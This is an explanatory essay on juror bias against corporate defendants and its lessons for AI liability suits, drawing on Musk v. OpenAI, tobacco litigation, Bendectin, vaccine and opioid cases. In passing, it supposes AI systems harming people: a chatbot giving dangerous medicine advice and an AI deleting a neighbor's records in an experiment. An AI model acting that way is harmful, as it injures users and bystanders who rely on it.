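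To separate the effect of wealth from that of corporate status, MacCoun, in *Differential Treatment of Corporate Defendants by Juries*, gave people on jury duty the same case with a poor individual, a rich individual, or a corporation with the rich individual's assets as the defendant. In his first experiment, the corporation lost more often and had to pay more than the equally rich person, so wealth alone could not explain the difference. According to Haselow, Despodova and colleagues (2026), mock jurors in an earlier experiment by Hans and a colleague assumed that a corporation had more money than an individual and awarded more against it. But *Putting a Face on the Corporate Defendant* (2011) attributes those higher awards more to a wish to punish bad behavior than to the defendant's wealth.

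Court records look worse for companies than experiments do. In *Twelve Merry Men?*, Lee and Waters (2009) found that experiments tend to make the "Robin Hood jury" look like a myth, while studies of actual verdicts tend to show that the defendant's identity matters. I give the experiments more weight on bias, because people who sue companies may have worse injuries or better evidence than people who sue their neighbors, and only an experiment can hold the facts constant. But most of this research is more than twenty years old, and if Orrick's trend is right, jurors have since become more hostile to corporations.

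For AI companies, being held to a higher standard may matter more than being disliked. A juror with no opinion about AI can still think that a company that tests its chatbot for months should know that it gives dangerous answers about medicines. The trial consultant Jorge Monroy, in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, expects jurors to see unexpected behavior by an AI as foreseeable and as evidence of weak safeguards. If he is right, arguing that nobody could have predicted the behavior would be a poor defense.

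### What courts filter out

Courts use jury selection, jury instructions and review by judges to keep bias out of verdicts. *Musk v. OpenAI*, tried in Oakland, California, in spring 2026, shows how selection works when most people already have an opinion. Elon Musk, the world's richest person, helped found OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, as a nonprofit. He accused its leaders of turning a charity into a business for their own gain.

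Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers sent questionnaires to potential jurors, and she and the lawyers then questioned 40 of them for five hours, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk v. Altman Jurors ‘Rose Up to the Plate,’ Judge Seats Nine* (2026). Some feared that AI would replace jobs, but more of the harsh remarks were about Musk. Courthouse News' *Jury selection commences in Musk-Altman feud* reports that the judge refused to excuse people who had called him a "world-class jerk" and "greedy, racist and homophobic". "The reality is people don't like him," she said. Musk's lawyer asked her to remove three jurors as biased or otherwise unfit, and she refused each time, according to Piedmont Exedra. Each side could also strike five jurors without giving a reason. Musk's side struck five and OpenAI's struck four.

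Those strikes removed some of Musk's harshest critics. Some of the nine jurors who served had still voiced concerns about Musk or AI but promised to set them aside, according to WIRED's *Some Musk v. Altman Jurors Don't Like Elon Musk*.

Jury selection also depends on people being honest about themselves. According to Bloomberg Government's *Musk v. Altman Case Will Test Jury Process for Rich and Famous* (2026), lawyers worry about "stealth jurors", who hide an agenda to get onto a jury, and both sides in the case could search potential jurors' social media for signs of one. Professional jury consultants may not be much help. According to Carlson and Naik's *Predicting Juror Predisposition Using Machine Learning* (2026), earlier studies of whether consultants can predict a juror's leanings had mixed results, and few properly compared the consultants with guessing.

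Judges then instruct jurors to ignore their prejudices, but it is hard to tell whether this works. Researchers can ask jurors afterwards, but *Empirical Analysis of Juries in Tort Cases* warns that jurors can't reliably report whether a forbidden topic affected their verdict, particularly if admitting it would embarrass them. The jury consultant Ellen Leggett told Bloomberg that personalities matter early in a trial, but that "the evidence in the case takes over". She has watched many trials, though she was giving her impression rather than a measurement.

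Judges reviewing a verdict catch bias mainly when it produces a huge punitive award. They would probably miss a juror who thinks Ruiz was a fool to trust a chatbot and assigns her 40 percent of the fault. In a study by Nguyen and colleagues, participants who moved a percentage across a legal cutoff usually explained the change with a new argument about the facts and did not mention the money. If courts required jurors to give written reasons, their reasons might reveal less bias than you would hope. The expert jurors Frazier proposes could hide their prejudices just as easily.

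### The verdict in *Musk v. OpenAI*

After three weeks of testimony, the nine jurors took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, so the judge could have rejected it, but she adopted it the same day, May 18, and dismissed his claims (AP, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). She said a "substantial amount of evidence" supported the finding (Fortune, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI*, 2026).

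A jury drawn from a public that distrusts AI companies found for a very prominent one on a technical ground. This is weak evidence against the idea that hostile jurors will ignore any rule that favors such a company. The 65 percent in Orrick's survey may be less willing to set the law aside in a courtroom than their answers suggest.

The verdict in Musk's suit against OpenAI is weak evidence of how jurors would treat AI companies in other cases. The jurors did not decide whether OpenAI had done wrong, and Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reports that they did not reach the claim that Microsoft had helped it. Musk owned a competing AI company, so jurors who disliked the industry had no obvious side to take, and jurors who disliked Musk could have been glad to rule against him. He had lost money and influence, not his health, and the jury would not have set damages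 even if he had won. Ruiz's jurors would see a sick woman and have only one AI company to be angry at.

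## Did public anger make tobacco companies answerable?

Public anger increased what tobacco companies had to pay, but most of that anger came after the evidence against them. Smokers began suing cigarette makers in 1954, and the industry faced about 300 such suits before it lost one in June 1988, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Firm Held Liable in Smoking Death*. The companies began paying large sums only in the late 1990s, after their internal papers had come out and the states had sued them over the cost of treating smokers.

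### Why smokers kept losing

Rose Cipollone of New Jersey smoked from the age of 16 until she died of lung cancer at 58. She and her husband Antonio sued three companies, and their lawyers won the right to search the industry's files. An encyclopedia entry, *Cipollone v. Liggett Group*, quotes a 1961 report from Liggett, which made her first brands. The report described ingredients of the company's cigarettes as "cancer-causing" and "poisonous" and also as "pleasurable, and flavorful". In a 1972 memo, an industry lobbyist praised a strategy of "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it".

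The companies' lawyers called the documents a sideshow. They described Cipollone as a strong-willed, well-informed woman who had chosen to smoke despite the anti-smoking articles she read and her husband's pleas to quit. Her lawyers said she was addicted and pointed out that she had kept smoking after surgeons removed part of a lung.

The six jurors (one smoker, two former smokers and three nonsmokers) deliberated for five days. They rejected the fraud and conspiracy claims. They agreed that Liggett should have warned smokers before 1966, but they put 80 percent of the fault on Cipollone, as the Los Angeles Times' *Smoke Bomb* reports. New Jersey barred damages for a plaintiff more at fault than the defendant, so her estate got nothing. Antonio Cipollone won $400,000 on a different claim, that Liggett had broken a promise in its advertising, which had included the slogan "Play Safe--Smoke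 Chesterfield".

Cipollone's jurors had seen embarrassing tobacco company documents and still blamed her for most of what happened. Ana Ruiz runs the same risk with her chatbot, since she too was both the user and the victim.

Winning also cost far more than it paid. The Cipollones' lawyers put more than $2 million of time and expenses into the case. The defendants then asked Antonio Cipollone to pay about $235,000 of their costs, for items such as transcripts and witnesses' travel, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988). The Los Angeles Times opinion piece *With Tobacco Firms Liable, Cost to Nonsmokers Eases* put the cost of the industry's defense team at $20 million and argued that the companies had frightened lawyers away for years by boasting about such spending.

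Federal law gave the companies a further defense. Congress required warning labels on cigarette packs from 1966 and tightened the law in 1969. In 1992 the US Supreme Court ruled in Cipollone's case that the 1969 version preempted claims that companies should have put stronger warnings in their later advertising. It also preempted claims that they had "neutralized" the official label with cheerful marketing, as the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *R.J. Reynolds Tobacco Co. et al. v. Engle et al* (2007) explains. The ruling still allowed claims over broken promises and outright lies. But an appeals court had already thrown out the $400,000 award and ordered a new trial. The family's lawyers dropped the case later in 1992, and Liggett never paid.

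### Documents, and a plaintiff that had never smoked

In 1994 someone anonymously mailed about 4,000 pages of the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson's internal papers to Stanton Glantz, a professor and anti-smoking campaigner in San Francisco. Minnesota sued the industry the same year, and its case made millions more pages public, according to *Fighting Tobacco Smoking*. The documents showed that the companies had concealed what they knew about the harm of smoking and misled governments, the press and their customers.

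Jurors began to respond in 1996, when a jury in Jacksonville, Florida, awarded $750,000 to a smoker whose lawyers had used some of the leaked papers against Brown & Williamson. Philip Morris was not a defendant, but its shares lost more than 10 percent of their value, according to CancerNetwork's *Jury Decision Rattles Tobacco Company Stock Prices*. Investors expected more verdicts against tobacco companies.

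States were better plaintiffs than individual smokers because the companies could not blame a state for choosing to smoke. From 1994 on, states sued to recover what they had spent treating sick smokers through Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes. They alleged that the companies had hidden the dangers of smoking, manipulated nicotine levels to keep smokers addicted and conspired to keep less risky products off the market, according to *Tobacco Settlement* (2007), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. Florida's legislature went further and amended its Medicaid law in 1994 so that companies could not use the smoker's own carelessness as a defense.

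Florida settled in 1997 for several billion dollars, including $200 million for a program to reduce smoking among minors. Mississippi, Texas and Minnesota also settled separately. None of the four cases reached a verdict, though Minnesota's was within hours of going to the jury.

### What the 1998 settlement bought

In November 1998 the four largest companies signed the Master Settlement Agreement with the other 46 states. The companies promised to pay about $206 billion over the first 25 years and to keep paying for as long as they sell cigarettes in the country.

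The companies also accepted limits on their marketing, set out in the text published by the Idaho Attorney General (2018). They could no longer target people under 18, use cartoons, pay for cigarettes to appear in films or sell clothing with brand names on it. They had 150 days to take down their billboards, and they could give out free samples only in places closed to minors. Each company also had to appoint a senior manager to look for ways to reduce youth smoking.

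A legislature would have struggled to impose some of these rules, because companies can challenge advertising bans as violations of free speech. Terms that a company accepts by contract "are not subject to constitutional defenses", according to *The Master Settlement Agreement* by the National Association of Attorneys General. However, the settlement did nothing to make cigarettes less dangerous. It also did not establish federal authority over tobacco products, as the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids complained.

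Smokers paid for much of the settlement. The companies immediately raised prices by 45 cents a pack, and consumption fell about 6.5 percent in 1999, mostly because of price increases. US cigarette consumption fell by more than half between 1998 and 2019, and regular smoking among high school students fell from 36.4 percent in 1997 to 6.0 percent in 2019. The attorneys general credit the settlement for these declines. It surely helped, but cigarette taxes and smoke-free laws also spread during those years.

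The agreement placed no restrictions on how states could spend the money. GAO asked them what they did with it between 2000 and 2005.

| Use | Billions of dollars | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Health care | 16.8 | 30.0% |
| Budget shortfalls | 12.8 | 22.9% |
| Not yet allocated | 6.6 | 11.9% |
| General purposes | 4.0 | 7.1% |
| Infrastructure | 3.4 | 6.0% |
| Education | 3.1 | 5.5% |
| Debt service on settlement-backed bonds | 3.0 | 5.4% |
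| Tobacco control | 1.9 | 3.5% |
| Economic development in tobacco regions | 1.5 | 2.7% |
| Payments to tobacco growers | 0.5 | 0.9% |
| Other | 2.4 | 4.2% |

States gave tobacco regions and growers slightly more than they gave tobacco control, which still gets a small share. According to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Broken Promises to Our Children*, states will spend 3.4 percent of their $21.7 billion in tobacco taxes and settlement money on prevention and help with quitting in fiscal year 2026, and tobacco companies spend nearly 12 times that amount on marketing.

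The payments also gave the states a financial stake in cigarette sales, because the amount falls when people buy fewer packs. By 2005, 15 states had raised about $16 billion by selling bonds backed by future payments. An attorney general whose state depends on that income has a reason not to bankrupt the companies.

### The $145 billion verdict

In 1994, lawyers in Florida began a class action, a single suit on behalf of many people with similar claims. It eventually covered an estimated 700,000 Floridians with diseases caused by addiction to cigarettes. In July 1999, after a year-long first phase, the jury found against the companies on every count. It later awarded $12.7 million in compensation to three smokers and $145 billion in punitive damages to the whole class, or about $207,000 per member.

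An appeals court reversed all of it in 2003. It held that misconduct by the smokers' lawyers had tainted the trial and that the award would bankrupt the companies, which Florida law does not allow, according to Tobacco Control Laws' *Liggett Group Inc. et al. v. Engle*. In *Howard A. Engle, M.D., et al. vs. Liggett Group, Inc., et al* (2006), the Supreme Court of Florida unanimously rejected the $145 billion as excessive and broke up the class, because each smoker's illness and share of the blame needed separate proof. The justices condemned some of the lawyers' arguments, but a majority did not think those arguments had tainted the findings from the first phase.

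Most of those findings survived, including that smoking causes several of the diseases at issue, that nicotine is addictive, that the companies had been negligent and sold defective cigarettes, and that they had agreed to conceal health information. Class members had a year to file their own suits, in which the companies could not contest those findings again. About 8,000 suits followed, and the US Supreme Court declined to intervene in 2007.

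Jurors in the new trials still blamed smokers, but that blame reduced awards instead of barring them. One jury put 58 percent of the fault on Stuart Hess, who had died at 55, and still awarded his widow damages, because Florida then reduced awards in proportion to fault even when the smoker was mostly to blame. In another case, a jury put 49 percent of the fault on the smoker and awarded his widow $90 million, which the judge cut to $46.3 million, according to Horvitz & Levy's *Another Punitive Damages Award in Florida Tobacco Litigation* (2010). New Jersey's rule would have defeated a negligence claim like the Hess family's. Florida adopted a similar rule for most negligence cases in 2023, so an injured chatbot user there now faces odds closer to Rose Cipollone's.

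In another case, a Los Angeles jury in 2002 ordered Philip Morris to pay one smoker $28 billion in punitive damages, which the judge reduced to $28 million. The jurors had estimated that only one in 28,000 Californians made ill by tobacco ever sues, so they multiplied a typical $1 million award by 28,000. In 2007 the US Supreme Court ruled, in a different smoker's case, that jurors may not punish a company for harm to people outside the lawsuit. The ruling also bars juries in AI cases from multiplying an award by the number of users a chatbot has misled.

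### What California's voters did

In November 1988, five months after the Cipollone verdict, 58 percent of California voters approved Proposition 99. It added 25 cents to the tax on a pack of cigarettes and set aside a fifth of the revenue for reducing tobacco use, including an advertising campaign against smoking. Abadie, Diamond and Hainmueller's *Synthetic Control Methods for Comparative Case Studies* reports that tobacco lobbyists spent ten times as much in the state in 1991–1992 as in 1985–1986. Lawmakers diverted much of the money to unrelated medical services in 1991, and the governor halted the advertising campaign in 1992. The American Lung Association sued and got the campaign restored with a smaller budget.

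Smoking was already falling faster in California than elsewhere, so a simple before-and-after comparison would overstate the measure's effect. Abadie and colleagues therefore built a "synthetic California", a weighted average of five other states (mainly Utah, Nevada and Montana) that closely tracked California's cigarette sales until 1988. Between 1989 and 2000, California's annual sales averaged almost 20 packs per person lower than the synthetic state's, a reduction of about a quarter. The researchers ran the same test on 38 states that had passed no such program, and none diverged as sharply from its synthetic version, relative to how closely the two had matched before.

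Later work suggests a smaller effect. *Synthetic Difference in Differences* (Arkhangelsky, Athey and colleagues, 2018) estimated a drop of 13.4 packs, using a method that also adjusts for lasting differences between states. That would still be a large drop, but the standard error was 7.6, which gives a 95 percent margin of error of about 15 packs either way, so this estimate alone cannot rule out that the measure had no effect. *A L-infinity Norm Synthetic Control Approach* (2025) also concluded that the standard estimate was too high, though it found a reduction with every method it tried.

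Some claims about savings need more caution. Lightwood, Anderson and Glantz (2023), in *Smoking and healthcare expenditure reductions associated with the California Tobacco Control Program*, credit the program with cutting health spending by up to $816 billion at a cost of $3.5 billion. They concede that a predictive model like theirs cannot by itself establish cause, and Glantz is the campaigner who received the leaked papers.

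Proposition 99 probably prevented more illness than any smoker's lawsuit did. But it worked by making smokers pay more and persuading them to quit, and did not hold any company responsible for past harm. A tax on chatbots would likewise reduce their use without making their answers safer.

### A judge, then a regulator

The federal government sued the companies in 1999 under a racketeering law that Congress wrote to fight organized crime. Because the government sought court orders and the return of profits instead of damages, a judge decided the case without a jury. In 2006 Judge Gladys Kessler found that the companies had coordinated their publicity, research and marketing to deceive the public about disease, addiction, nicotine levels and their pursuit of young smokers. Her finding of fraud did not depend on angry jurors, and the jurors in the 1988 Cipollone case had refused to find fraud.

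The judge had less power to punish the companies than a jury. An appeals court had already ruled that the government could not take their past profits. She banned descriptions such as "light" and "low tar" and ordered the companies to publish corrections, but appeals delayed the first corrections until 2017.

Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authority over tobacco products in 2009. The agency can set standards for what cigarettes contain, but it cannot ban them or require companies to remove all the nicotine. Congress left state product liability suits in place, whereas in 1986 it had moved most vaccine injury claims out of the ordinary courts.

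### Which came first, the anger or the evidence?

Americans had turned against cigarettes once before. Washington State banned their sale in 1893, and 15 other states passed similar measures over the next 30 years, mostly for moral reasons. All of those laws were gone long before the modern campaign began.

The second time, the science came before the public anger. In January 1954 the companies, worried by reports linking smoking to cancer, ran an advertisement in more than 400 newspapers to reassure the public. For the next three decades, growing awareness of the danger helped them in court, because jurors thought smokers had known the risk. That changed with proof that the companies had lied, much of which came from lawsuits. The order was roughly science, lawsuits, documents, anger and then settlement. Proposition 99 is the main exception, because Californians voted for it before most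 of the documents came out.

Anger did not always speed up regulation. In June 1997 the companies offered a national deal in which they would pay $368.5 billion and accept FDA authority in return for limits on lawsuits. Many of their critics rejected the limits. The Senate took up a harsher bill, the companies withdrew their support, and the bill died in June 1998. The settlement reached five months later was smaller and did not include FDA authority, which took another 11 years.

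The attorneys general changed the companies' marketing most directly. Juries changed it indirectly by making trials too risky for the companies. Price increases did more to change how much people smoked. Until 2009, no venue had general authority over the design of the cigarette itself.

### What carries over to AI

The habit of blaming the user carries over most clearly from tobacco to AI. Widespread distrust of AI may strengthen it, since a company can argue that everybody knows chatbots make mistakes, much as tobacco lawyers argued that everybody knew smoking was dangerous. On-screen disclaimers would support the same argument. This argument doesn't work against plaintiffs who never used the product, such as the neighbor in Nguyen and colleagues' experiment whose records an AI deleted.

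A state could also sue over its own costs, but it would have to show how large they were. Federal health officials could attribute about $76 billion a year in medical spending to smoking, using decades of research on one product and a known set of diseases. An injury like Ruiz's would be hard to identify in a state's Medicaid records.

Proving what happened to one person should be easier in AI cases than it was for smokers. Cipollone's lawyers had to argue about whether cigarettes had caused her particular tumor, while a saved conversation can show what a chatbot told Ruiz and when. Proving concealment may be harder, because the leading AI companies publish many of their own safety test results, including bad ones. Discovery would matter most where the companies' private messages contradict those results.

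A negotiated settlement could also work well for AI. AI companies may claim that rules on what a chatbot can say violate free speech, and a settlement would avoid that dispute, as the 1998 agreement did for tobacco advertising. The terms would have to differ, because public health officials wanted people to stop smoking, which cutting sales achieved, while few people want to end the use of AI. An AI settlement would have to improve the product, which the 1998 agreement did not attempt.

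AI also changes faster than cigarettes did. The Master Settlement Agreement came 44 years after the first smoker's lawsuit, and people were still smoking much the same product. AI companies release new models every few months, so by the time a jury hears about a dangerous one, its maker may have stopped offering it.

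## What happened when juries judged unpopular drugs and vaccines?

Cigarettes did cause the diseases that smokers sued over, so the public's anger at tobacco companies eventually matched the evidence. Public alarm about medicines has matched the evidence less closely. Americans have sued over a morning-sickness pill that turned out to be safe, a whooping-cough vaccine with common minor side effects and disputed serious ones, a painkiller that raised the risk of heart attacks, and opioids that fed an epidemic of addiction.

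### A false alarm about morning sickness

Bendectin, which in its final form combined an antihistamine with vitamin B6, won FDA approval in 1956. At its peak, as many as a quarter of pregnant women in the United States took it, according to *FDA Approval of Doxylamine–Pyridoxine Therapy for Use in Pregnancy* (Slaughter, Hearns-Stokes and colleagues, 2014). Two other drugs taken in pregnancy, thalidomide and diethylstilbestrol, had already harmed children. When letters in medical journals began linking Bendectin to birth defects, the press and law firms publicized the claim. More than 300 suits were pending by 1983.

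The research did not support them. In 1980 an FDA advisory committee reviewed 13 studies. Eleven found no increase in birth defects and two suggested a weak link with heart defects and cleft palate. The committee concluded unanimously that the data as a whole showed no association. Better evidence came after the maker, Merrell Dow, stopped selling the drug in 1983. Birth defects were as common in 1985–1987 as in 1978–1980, when use was at its height. If the drug had been causing many of them, the rate should have dropped.

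Merrell Dow said it withdrew Bendectin for financial reasons. Its insurance premiums had reached $10 million a year, only $3 million less than its total income from the drug. The withdrawal may also have harmed pregnant women. Hospital admissions for nausea and vomiting in pregnancy rose from 7 per 1,000 live births in 1974–1980 to 15 or 16 in 1981–1987. The withdrawal can't explain the whole increase, because the second period starts two years before the drug was withdrawn, although frightened women may already have stopped taking it. Slaughter and colleagues worked for the FDA and were explaining its decision to approve the same combination again in 2013, under the name Diclegis.

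Juries usually sided with Merrell Dow, the maker of Bendectin. *Bendectin litigation*, in the trade newsletter Pink Sheet, counted 16 verdicts, two of them in West Germany, and the company had won 13. The trial judge overturned one of its three losses. In 1984 Merrell Dow tried to settle the litigation for $120 million, but the settlement fell through. "The law has made a devastation and called it a settlement," the New York Times wrote in an editorial quoted by the National Academies. No plaintiff collected any damages in twenty years of litigation, according to the law professor Joseph Sanders in *Bendectin on Trial*.

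Sanders (1993) was nonetheless worried by the verdicts that went the other way, and concluded from the transcripts of six trials that a trial cannot adequately convey the weight of scientific opinion to lay jurors. That is plausible, since each side brings its own experts, which can make a lopsided field look evenly split. But by the Pink Sheet's count, most verdicts matched the science anyway. The number of claims and the price of insuring against them drove the drug off the market.

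### Judges start screening the experts

Bendectin's lasting place in American law comes from lawsuits brought in California by Jason Daubert and Eric Schuller, two children with serious birth defects, and their parents. Merrell Dow moved the cases to federal court. The company's expert had reviewed the published studies of human patients and found none that showed the drug caused birth defects. The families' eight experts relied on animal and test-tube experiments, the drug's chemical structure and recalculations of published data. The lower courts refused to consider their testimony because other scientists did not generally accept their methods.

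In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals, Inc.* (1993), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected general acceptance as the sole test for admitting scientific testimony. It told federal judges to decide for themselves whether an expert's reasoning is scientifically valid and fits the facts of the case. A judge can ask whether the theory has been tested and peer reviewed, how often the method gives wrong results and how widely scientists accept it.

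This rule was looser on paper, but in practice it made judges responsible for examining the science before jurors heard it. When the Daubert case went back to the appeals court, the court again rejected the families' experts. The lesson for corporate lawyers, according to FindLaw's *Products Liability Update*, was that vigorously attacking the plaintiffs' medical theories and experts may be the best way to contain a mass of similar suits.

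The rule applies to every expert in a federal trial, including those with sound evidence that a product is dangerous. It burdens plaintiffs most, because they have to prove causation and the company does not have to disprove it. Without an admissible expert, a plaintiff with a complicated injury usually loses before the case reaches a jury.

### Vaccine claims leave the jury

The older vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis (whooping cough), known as DTP, had a worse safety record than Bendectin. About half of the children who received it had minor reactions such as fever or a sore arm, and about 6 in 10,000 had a seizure brought on by fever, according to Decker and Edwards (2021), in *Pertussis (Whooping Cough)*. Parents feared that the vaccine caused permanent brain damage. A 1982 NBC documentary, *DPT: Vaccine Roulette*, alleged that it did, according to *Vaccine Hesitancy*,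 a review of public distrust of vaccination.

Scientists took years to sort this out. In the early 1990s the Institute of Medicine, which advises the government, found no causal link between the shot and sudden infant death but judged that the evidence favored a link with acute encephalopathy, a sudden brain illness. It had one systematic study of lasting damage to go on. Decker and Edwards describe a later explanation, unavailable to jurors in the 1980s, that fever from the shot probably revealed a genetic form of epilepsy some children already had.

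People filed nine product liability suits against makers of the DTP vaccine between 1978 and 1981, and more than 200 a year by the mid-1980s, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth LLC* (2011). Two of the three American manufacturers left the market. The third, Lederle, estimated that its potential liability was 200 times its annual sales. When Lederle had production problems in 1984, the country ran short of the vaccine.

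A shortage of whooping cough vaccine could have killed children. In Japan, publicity about side effects led the authorities to stop vaccinating infants and toddlers in 1975, and reported whooping cough cases rose from 206 in 1971 to more than 13,000 in 1979.

Congress responded with the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986, which requires people to file a claim with a compensation program before they can sue a manufacturer for more than $1,000.

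| | Lawsuit before a jury | Vaccine program |
|---|---|---|
| Opponent | The manufacturer | The Secretary of Health and Human Services |
| Who decides | Jurors | One of eight special masters, whom federal judges appoint for four-year terms |
| What the claimant must prove | A defect or carelessness, and that it caused the injury | That the injury is on an official list and began within a set time, or that the vaccine caused it |
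| Punitive damages | Possible | None |
| Claimant's lawyer | Usually takes a share of the award | Paid by the program, even for many losing claims |
| Source of the money | The manufacturer or its insurer | A 75-cent tax on each dose |

If a child develops an injury on the official list, called the Vaccine Injury Table, within the number of hours or days given there, the law presumes that the vaccine caused it, and the government has to prove otherwise. For any other injury, the family needs a medical theory connecting the vaccine to it, a logical sequence of cause and effect, and suitable timing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Vaccine Injury Compensation Program and the Office of Special Masters* (2026). Families don't have to show that the vaccine was defective. Awards cover medical care, lost earnings, and pain and suffering, and the award for a death is fixed at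 $250,000.

By August 1, 2026, the program had compensated 13,310 claims and dismissed 13,360, according to *Data & Statistics* (2026) from HRSA, the federal agency that handles the program's medical side. The program had spent nearly $5.7 billion, including about $650 million on lawyers. The rest comes to roughly $378,000 per paid claimant. DTP claims succeeded less often than average, with 1,274 of 3,986 compensated. About 60 percent of awards come from settlements in which the government has not accepted that the vaccine caused the injury, so a payment doesn't establish the cause.

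Congress intended the program's special masters to rule within 240 days, but cases take two to three years on average, and more than 3,400 were waiting in September 2025.

### The girl whose case tested the bargain

Hannah Bruesewitz had her first seizure within 24 hours of a DTP dose in April 1992, when she was six months old, and more than a hundred over the next month. Her parents petitioned the program in 1995. A special master denied their claim, though the program paid their lawyers $126,800. In 2005 they rejected the ruling and sued, as the Act allows, arguing that Lederle's vaccine was defectively designed.

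The Supreme Court ruled against them in 2011 by six votes to two, holding that the Act preempts every design-defect claim over a vaccine's side effects. Families can still sue over a badly made batch and, in limited circumstances, over inadequate warnings. Justice Antonin Scalia's opinion describes a deal in which manufacturers fund compensation and in return avoid the cost of lawsuits and "the occasional disproportionate jury verdict". Congress had left hard scientific judgments about vaccine design to regulators instead of jurors. The Court called that choice sensible but did not decide whether jurors would have done worse.

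The House committee behind the Act had worried more about jurors' sympathy than about their dislike of drug companies. Its report predicted that a jury would struggle to rule for an innocent manufacturer if an innocent child then had no other recourse. That sympathy would also work against a company with a good reputation.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting with Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, would have allowed a suit where a safer design was feasible without raising the cost or making the vaccine less useful. She doubted that regulators alone would push companies to improve their vaccines. The history of DTP partly supports her view. Lederle's version was first federally approved in 1948, and Japan had used only a gentler "acellular" type since 1981, eleven years before Hannah's dose. But protection from the acellular vaccines fades, which has contributed to the return of whooping cough.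 A jury comparing the two designs would have had to weigh seizures in some babies against infections in others, with one of the injured children in the courtroom.

Special masters now decide these claims instead of jurors, but distrust of vaccines can still affect the claims through a president's choice of Secretary of Health and Human Services. The secretary can add injuries to the table or remove them, subject to challenge in court. The department added certain shoulder injuries in 2017, published a rule removing them in January 2021 and later rescinded that rule. The current secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., is a longtime anti-vaccine activist who launched a new push on vaccine injuries in October 2026, as Aboulenein reports in *Health Secretary Kennedy launches push on vaccine injuries*. The Congressional Research Service notes press speculation that Kennedy may try to add autism to the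 table.

### Vioxx and the missing blood clot

Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx in 2004 after a clinical trial showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Robert Ernst of Texas had taken it for eight months when he died of a sudden heart problem in 2001, aged 59. His widow Carol's case was the first to go to trial, and in 2005 the jury awarded her $253.4 million, including $229 million in punitive damages, according to Horvitz & Levy's *Merck Wins Appellate Reversals in Two Vioxx Cases* (2008). A Texas cap on punitive damages cut the total to about $26 million.

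In May 2008 a Texas appeals court overturned the remaining $26 million award. It accepted that Vioxx, at certain doses and over certain periods, was associated with heart trouble caused by blood clots. But nobody had found a clot in Ernst, and the judges dismissed expert testimony that he must have had one as conjecture, according to Drug Store News' *Texas court overturns $26 million Vioxx verdict* (2008). The court replaced its opinion in 2009, but Merck still won.

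Lawyers distinguish general causation, whether a product can cause an injury, from specific causation, whether it caused a particular person's injury. A drug that doubles the rate of heart attacks is plainly dangerous, but half of the heart attacks among its users would have happened anyway, and those look just like the ones the drug caused.

By May 2008, juries had sided with Merck in 12 Vioxx trials and with plaintiffs in five, according to Pink Sheet's *Vioxx verdict tossed* (2008). Appeals courts reduced or overturned some of the losses. Another Texas court threw out a $32 million verdict that the state's damages cap had already reduced to $7.75 million, and a New Jersey court removed $9 million in punitive damages from a $13.9 million award. New Jersey generally bars punitive damages for drugs the FDA has approved.

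Merck had nonetheless agreed in November 2007 to pay $4.85 billion to settle most of the outstanding claims, which came from tens of thousands of people. If it had kept losing five of every 17 trials, it would have lost thousands. The settlement cost about as much as 19 verdicts the size of Carol Ernst's original award, so Merck's record in court had probably kept the amount down. The trials it lost had given it reason to settle, even though Ernst herself received nothing from her verdict.

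### Opioids and the public nuisance claim

State and local governments had brought some 3,000 opioid suits against drugmakers, distributors and pharmacies by late 2021, according to Miller (2021), in *Oklahoma court overturns $465M opioid ruling against Johnson & Johnson*. Their central claim was public nuisance, an old claim against anyone who interferes with a right the whole community shares, such as by blocking a road or fouling a river. Tobacco companies had blamed smokers for choosing to smoke, but the opioid companies could not blame a county for taking their pills. The claim also let judges order the companies to pay for repairing the damage, which in this case meant years of addiction treatment.

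A judge in Oklahoma, sitting without a jury, issued the first big opioid judgment. After a 33-day trial, he ordered Johnson & Johnson in 2019 to pay $572 million for one year of the state's plan to deal with the epidemic, then cut the amount to $465 million to correct a calculation error, according to Product Law Perspective. The Oklahoma Supreme Court overturned the judgment by five votes to one in November 2021. It held that nuisance law did not cover the making, marketing and sale of prescription opioids, partly because Johnson & Johnson no longer controlled the pills after selling them to distributors. The justices also wrote that they would leave policy-making to "the legislative and executive branches", as quoted in BioSpace's *Oklahoma's Highest Court Overturns Landmark Opioid Verdict Against J&J*.

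In Ohio, a federal jury found CVS, Walgreens and Walmart liable for worsening the opioid epidemic in Lake and Trumbull counties, and in 2022 the counties won $650.9 million. The appeals court asked the Ohio Supreme Court whether state law allowed such a claim. In December 2024 the Ohio court answered that the legislature had abolished these claims when it passed the state's product liability statute, according to the Network for Public Health Law's *In re National Prescription Opiate Litigation*. That removed the legal basis of the award, regardless of the jury's view of the pharmacies' conduct.

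The settlements survived these defeats. One month after the Ohio ruling, the states announced a deal with Purdue Pharma, the maker of OxyContin, and its owners, the Sackler family. A bankruptcy judge approved the plan in November 2025, according to the New York Attorney General's *Attorney General James Secures Approval of Purdue Bankruptcy Plan* (2025), and it took effect on May 1, 2026. The plan provides about $7.4 billion, mostly from the Sacklers and mostly within three years. A new company, Knoa Pharma, has replaced Purdue. The states appointed its board, it may not market opioids, and the old owners must release more than 30 million internal documents, according to KTVU's *$7.4 billion Purdue Pharma, Sackler family opioid settlement now in effect*.

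Other opioid companies have agreed to pay about $50 billion, according to Newser's *Sackler Family Is Out of the Opioid Business for Good*. Governments receive most of the money. Individuals' share of the Purdue plan is about $850 million, and a person who can prove they were prescribed OxyContin may get around $8,000 or $16,000.

### Did the evidence decide the outcome?

Hostility to a drug or vaccine ended with jurors losing some of their power when the evidence of harm was weak, but the risk of verdicts led to large settlements when the evidence was strong.

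| Product | Evidence of harm | What the makers did | Who decides such claims now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bendectin | Weak | Withdrew it | Jurors, if a judge admits the experts |
| DTP vaccine | Good for minor reactions, disputed for brain damage | Two of three quit the US market | Special masters |
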